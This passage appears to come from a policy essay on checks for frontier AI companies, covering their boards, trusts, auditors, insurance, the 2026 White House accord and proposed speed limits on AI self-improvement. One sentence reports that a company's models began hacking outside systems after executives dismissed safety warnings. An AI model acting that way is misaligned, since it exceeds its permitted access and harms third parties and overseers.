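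Real dissenters need to be able to speak without losing their jobs. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied internal reporting systems at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies whose staff made more use of the systems later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, but staff at well-run companies may also be more willing to report, and the study can't fully separate these explanations. It also covers ordinary misconduct, which is much more common than a catastrophic fault.

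Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back equity that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after journalists revealed it. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, but the threat alone could have discouraged warnings.

All of these methods work on beliefs and information, not on the reward for winning.

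### OpenAI's board

OpenAI is the only one of the three leading AI companies whose board has publicly removed its chief executive. In November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

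The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but a competitor's offer to hire the company's staff could have left them with almost no employees. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale. A board may be weakest when competition is most intense, because talented staff can easily take their work elsewhere.

However, the dismissal wasn't a clear test of whthe board could act as a safety check. A law firm's review for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said that year that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, which would mean it had no chance to stop the launch.

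OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the directors of the company that develops and sells the models. At first the two boards had almost the same members, including Altman, so one was less likely to overrule the other. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release. Kolter does not sit on the company's board, so he has less reason to defend its commercial plans. But the committee relies heavily on management to tell it how dangerous a model is, and its role in OpenAI's 2026 pauses is unclear.

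### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 but gave the buyers little control. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, describes several classes of shares with different powers.

| Class | Held by | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, including for the other directors |
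| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few specified matters |

The board can overrule Amodei, and the Trust chooses most of the board's members. Anthropic introduced this arrangement in 2023 in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which says the Trust could encourage leaders to evaluate models carefully instead of putting speed above everything else. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and don't share in its profits, so they have less to gain from racing than its founders do.

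In practice, the Trust's directors were not a majority when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in October. The Trust had yet to fill one of its four seats after a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have won a vote on delaying a model even if every director chosen by the Trust had opposed him.

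The founders may also be able to overrule the Trust itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they can if the employees vote with them. This could protect Anthropic from trustees who misuse their power, but it weakens the Trust when it would matter most, when the founders and staff want to go ahead and the trustees object. The founders' special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

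Outsiders know less about what the Trust is told. According to loops, Anthropic must notify it before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the Trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. Any power to block decisions may therefore be limited to changes in the company's structure.

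Expertise in AI safety is another concern. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former central banker and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The board has a safety and risk committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* named only two members, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The committee and the Trust may depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the danger.

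The Trust has appointed directors, including the Novartis chief executive in April 2026, but there is no publicly known case of it removing a director or stopping a decision. This might mean that the trustees have supported the choices of Anthropic's leaders, or that they have been reluctant to confront them. The Trust's power to appoint directors also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

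The voting structure protects Anthropic from the takeover threat in Stein's model, because no outsider can gain control by buying its public shares. But Anthropic still has to pay for computing power. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy it at roughly $800 billion, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Some suppliers are also investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which provides computing equipment and has offered to help finance it, bought about $1 billion of shares at the listing. If Anthropic slowed down for long, it could struggle to meet its purchase commitments, even if its trustees were patient.

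### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Alphabet's chief executive can overrule Hassabis. Alphabet's board can remove its chief executive, but the Google co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the shareholder votes. Google DeepMind has internal councils that review safety and advise on decisions, but it has no counterpart to Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's foundation.

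DeepMind's founders wanted more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of negotiations over a separate legal structure for DeepMind, which would have limited Google's control of powerful AI. The parent company used its power in this case, but over governance rather than a particular model.

Alphabet's other businesses could make it more patient than a company that sells only AI, because it can survive a delayed model, and a patient parent company can restrain a reckless laboratory. But those businesses also give Alphabet more to protect, as Google's response to ChatGPT showed, and a parent company that feels threatened can hurry a cautious laboratory.

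## Rules and checks that bind every competitor

If a board slows its own company down, a rival may take the lead. A rule that binds every competitor avoids this problem, and competitors may want such a rule even while they are all taking the risk it would forbid.

The classic example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). In 1969 a blow from a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Newsweek reported that players still wouldn't choose to wear helmets, partly because many honestly believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player, quoted by Ormerod, said, "I don't because the other guys don't". Yet players almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret votes, according to the Taipei Times (2005).

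Suppose a player without a helmet gains an advantage worth 3 over opponents who wear one, but loses 2 from the risk of injury.

| Player's payoff | Opponents wear helmets | Opponents go bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| Player wears a helmet | 0 | −3 |
| Player goes bareheaded | 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 |

Going bareheaded is better by 1 whatever the opponents do, so everyone does it and gets −2. With a rule, everyone would get 0.

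The rule works even if nobody's view of the danger changes. Any player who rates the harm from injury between 0 and 3 will play bareheaded but vote for the rule. If years of competition lowered a player's estimate from 2 to 0.5, that player would still vote for it. Only a player who saw no danger would have no reason to. The same logic applies to Tan's race, where the shared loss cancels out when each player decides alone but counts when they choose a rule for both.

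However, hockey players mostly risk their own heads. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. AI companies might therefore vote for a weaker rule than the public needs. The experts put the chance of competition in AI causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 at 16.6 percent without new safeguards and below 10 percent with practical ones. These estimates are opinions, but they suggest many experts think the effects of competition are manageable.

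A rule for AI needs auditors because it is much harder to tell whether a company has tested a model properly than for a referee to see whether a player is wearing a helmet.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Auditors compete for customers too, and customers may prefer a lenient one. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more of the vehicles they tested and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed. Competition was not randomly assigned, but the lost customers help explain why an inspector would be lenient.

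Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a randomised trial at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, even when the true figures were higher.

For about half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had another team recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

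The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to measure than AI safety, which competent evaluators may honestly disagree about. But the trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report.

An AI company therefore shouldn't choose or directly pay its own evaluator. A regulator could license evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. A second team could repeat some of the tests. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a company and hopes to keep the contract for five years. The evaluator could lose $10 million by writing a damning report if the company awards the contract, but nothing if the regulator does.

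METR's review of Anthropic shows that evaluators can be frank under a voluntary arrangement, but a company can withdraw from one. Few organisations can currently evaluate frontier models, so a regulator might have to rotate among a handful of evaluators.

### How nuclear operators policed one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators realised that an accident at one company could threaten all of them, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year.

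INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other operators to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants but does not make the grades public. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described annual meetings where chief executives learned how one another's plants had done. INPO used the executives' concern about their standing to encourage safety, whereas a similar concern led the German fighter pilots to take more risk when someone they knew outshone them.

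Operators had reasons besides embarrassment to heed INPO. Their mutual insurer required them to belong to INPO and considered its grades when setting premiums. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but it was the commission that shut the plant down in 1987, after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty.

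Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades. INPO probably helped, but the commission had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which initially had no outside inspections or penalties, did worse. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance no faster than other companies.

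AI companies have a similar reason to police one another, since one company's disaster could lead to harsh rules for all. But most American nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could share what they learned without losing customers. An AI company that explains how it fixed a dangerous fault may help a direct rival.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, which gives the company a reason to count losses it might otherwise ignore. This reason weakens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

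Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. A precaution that costs $20 billion and halves the danger would save society $50 billion on average but the company only $5 billion. The company would therefore reject it, even if it judged the danger accurately. If its chief executive thought the chance of disaster was 0.1 percent, the precaution would seem to save the company only $0.5 billion.

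Compulsory insurance could help with this kind of misjudgement, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the danger, not the chief executive's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that inspected their customers, funded safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. But a company may take less care once someone else will pay for the damage, and some insurers have underpriced risks to win business. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

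An insurer can run out of money too. If it covers the first $100 billion of a $10 trillion loss, it bears only 1 percent of the harm and has little reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. The American nuclear industry has the same problem. Its operators jointly provide about $16 billion of cover for an accident, and the law limits their liability beyond that.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award extra damages for a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. A company would then pay for the risk while it could still afford to, and its managers would find it harder to treat a near miss as a success. But this works only if a dangerous system causes a smaller accident first.

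### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of checks the accord calls for: internal controls on models, an internal team to verify that they work, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

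*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start". On the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the accord can help only if executives listen to it.

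In October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that failing to take responsibility would "not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In December the companies agreed that, to carry out the accord, they would form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

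Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial. The accord could still become something like INPO, since the companies have agreed to meet regularly and set standards. But no regulator can shut down a company that ignores those standards, and no insurer charges it a higher premium.

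### Laws already in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars. The law doesn't require state approval before a release.

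The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Developers that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, which is 3,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. But a company may use a dangerous model for its own research before offering it to anyone in Europe.

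### Amodei's speed limit

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that US law cover the period before release as well. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed outside testers could block training or release. The law would also set capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

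The most unusual part is a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, a longer and compulsory version of the wait that Anthropic is trying out. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) linked the difference to competitive and investor pressure. The difference would fit a company that wants a longer wait but won't adopt it alone, like a hockey player who plays without a helmet but votes to require them. It would also fit a company that wants credit for supporting a rule it doesn't expect to pass.

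Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with about 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could continue with older models.

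Someone would have to check that companies were waiting. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The evidence from banking is encouraging. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found in 2020 that American banks that received more attention from supervisors made safer loans without growing more slowly. But bank supervisors can draw on decades of data about loan losses, while an AI evaluator may be looking for a kind of failure that has never happened.

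Legislation may also come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

### When companies may slow down together

AI companies that can't wait for a law could agree among themselves to slow down, but US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and good intentions may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

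Such agreements warrant suspicion. Three German carmakers secretly coordinated the size of the tanks that hold a fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more room for luggage, but the cars used less fluid and polluted more. In 2021 the European Commission fined two of the companies a total of €875 million and spared the third for revealing the cartel. AI companies that met in private to agree on a pace could likewise agree on weak safeguards.

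Companies can usually share information about hazards or adopt common tests without much legal risk. An agreement to delay models is riskier, so it would be safer if the government authorised and supervised it. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government has approved, though nobody has tested whether it would cover a slowdown in AI.

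### Capture and foreign rivals

A common objection is that the leading companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Testing and audits cost a large company relatively little but could keep a smaller rival out. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself, but also thinks an unrestrained race for customers and investment is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Those views support having rules but keeping Amodei from designing them. Limiting the rules to companies at the frontier would protect most start-ups, though it would still make catching up more expensive.

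Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to see things as its managers do. A 2009 review led by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators between companies and having others repeat their tests would help. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding companies liable, so capturing one federal agency would not remove every check. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

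Not all technology executives want a common rule. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements, but Zuckerberg has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

Another objection is that an American rule would not bind Chinese companies. According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Six 14-day waits would fit within that lead, but six waits of 60 to 90 days could use it up. The longer speed limit Amodei wants would therefore be hard to sustain unless China slowed down too.

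Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips while negotiating with its government. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If American companies release new models more slowly, Chinese companies may also learn less from them. But these replies are weaker if a Chinese company can build frontier models on its own, and negotiators would need a way to check that it was following any agreement.

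### How strong is the evidence for each check?

These ratings separate how well a check has worked elsewhere from how closely that setting resembles AI.

| Check | Evidence that it works | Resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A common rule, as in hockey | Moderate: clear logic and players' secret votes | Moderate: outsiders bear more of the harm, and violations are harder to see |
| Auditors whom the company doesn't choose or pay | Strong: a randomised trial | Moderate: pollution is easier to measure |
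| Supervisors inside the company | Moderate: comparisons between banks | Fairly close: both involve complex private companies |
| Industry self-policing | Moderate with a strong regulator, weak without one | Moderate: nuclear operators competed less |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Mixed | Poor for losses larger than the company or insurer can pay |
| A speed limit on AI research | Weak: theoretical models only | Close: Amodei designed it for AI |

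Six companies are too few for a trial like the one in Gujarat, but they release many models, so a regulator could run a trial across models while using the checks. If it assigned evaluators at random and had a second team repeat some of the tests, it could learn within a few years whether evaluators report fewer problems when the company chooses them.
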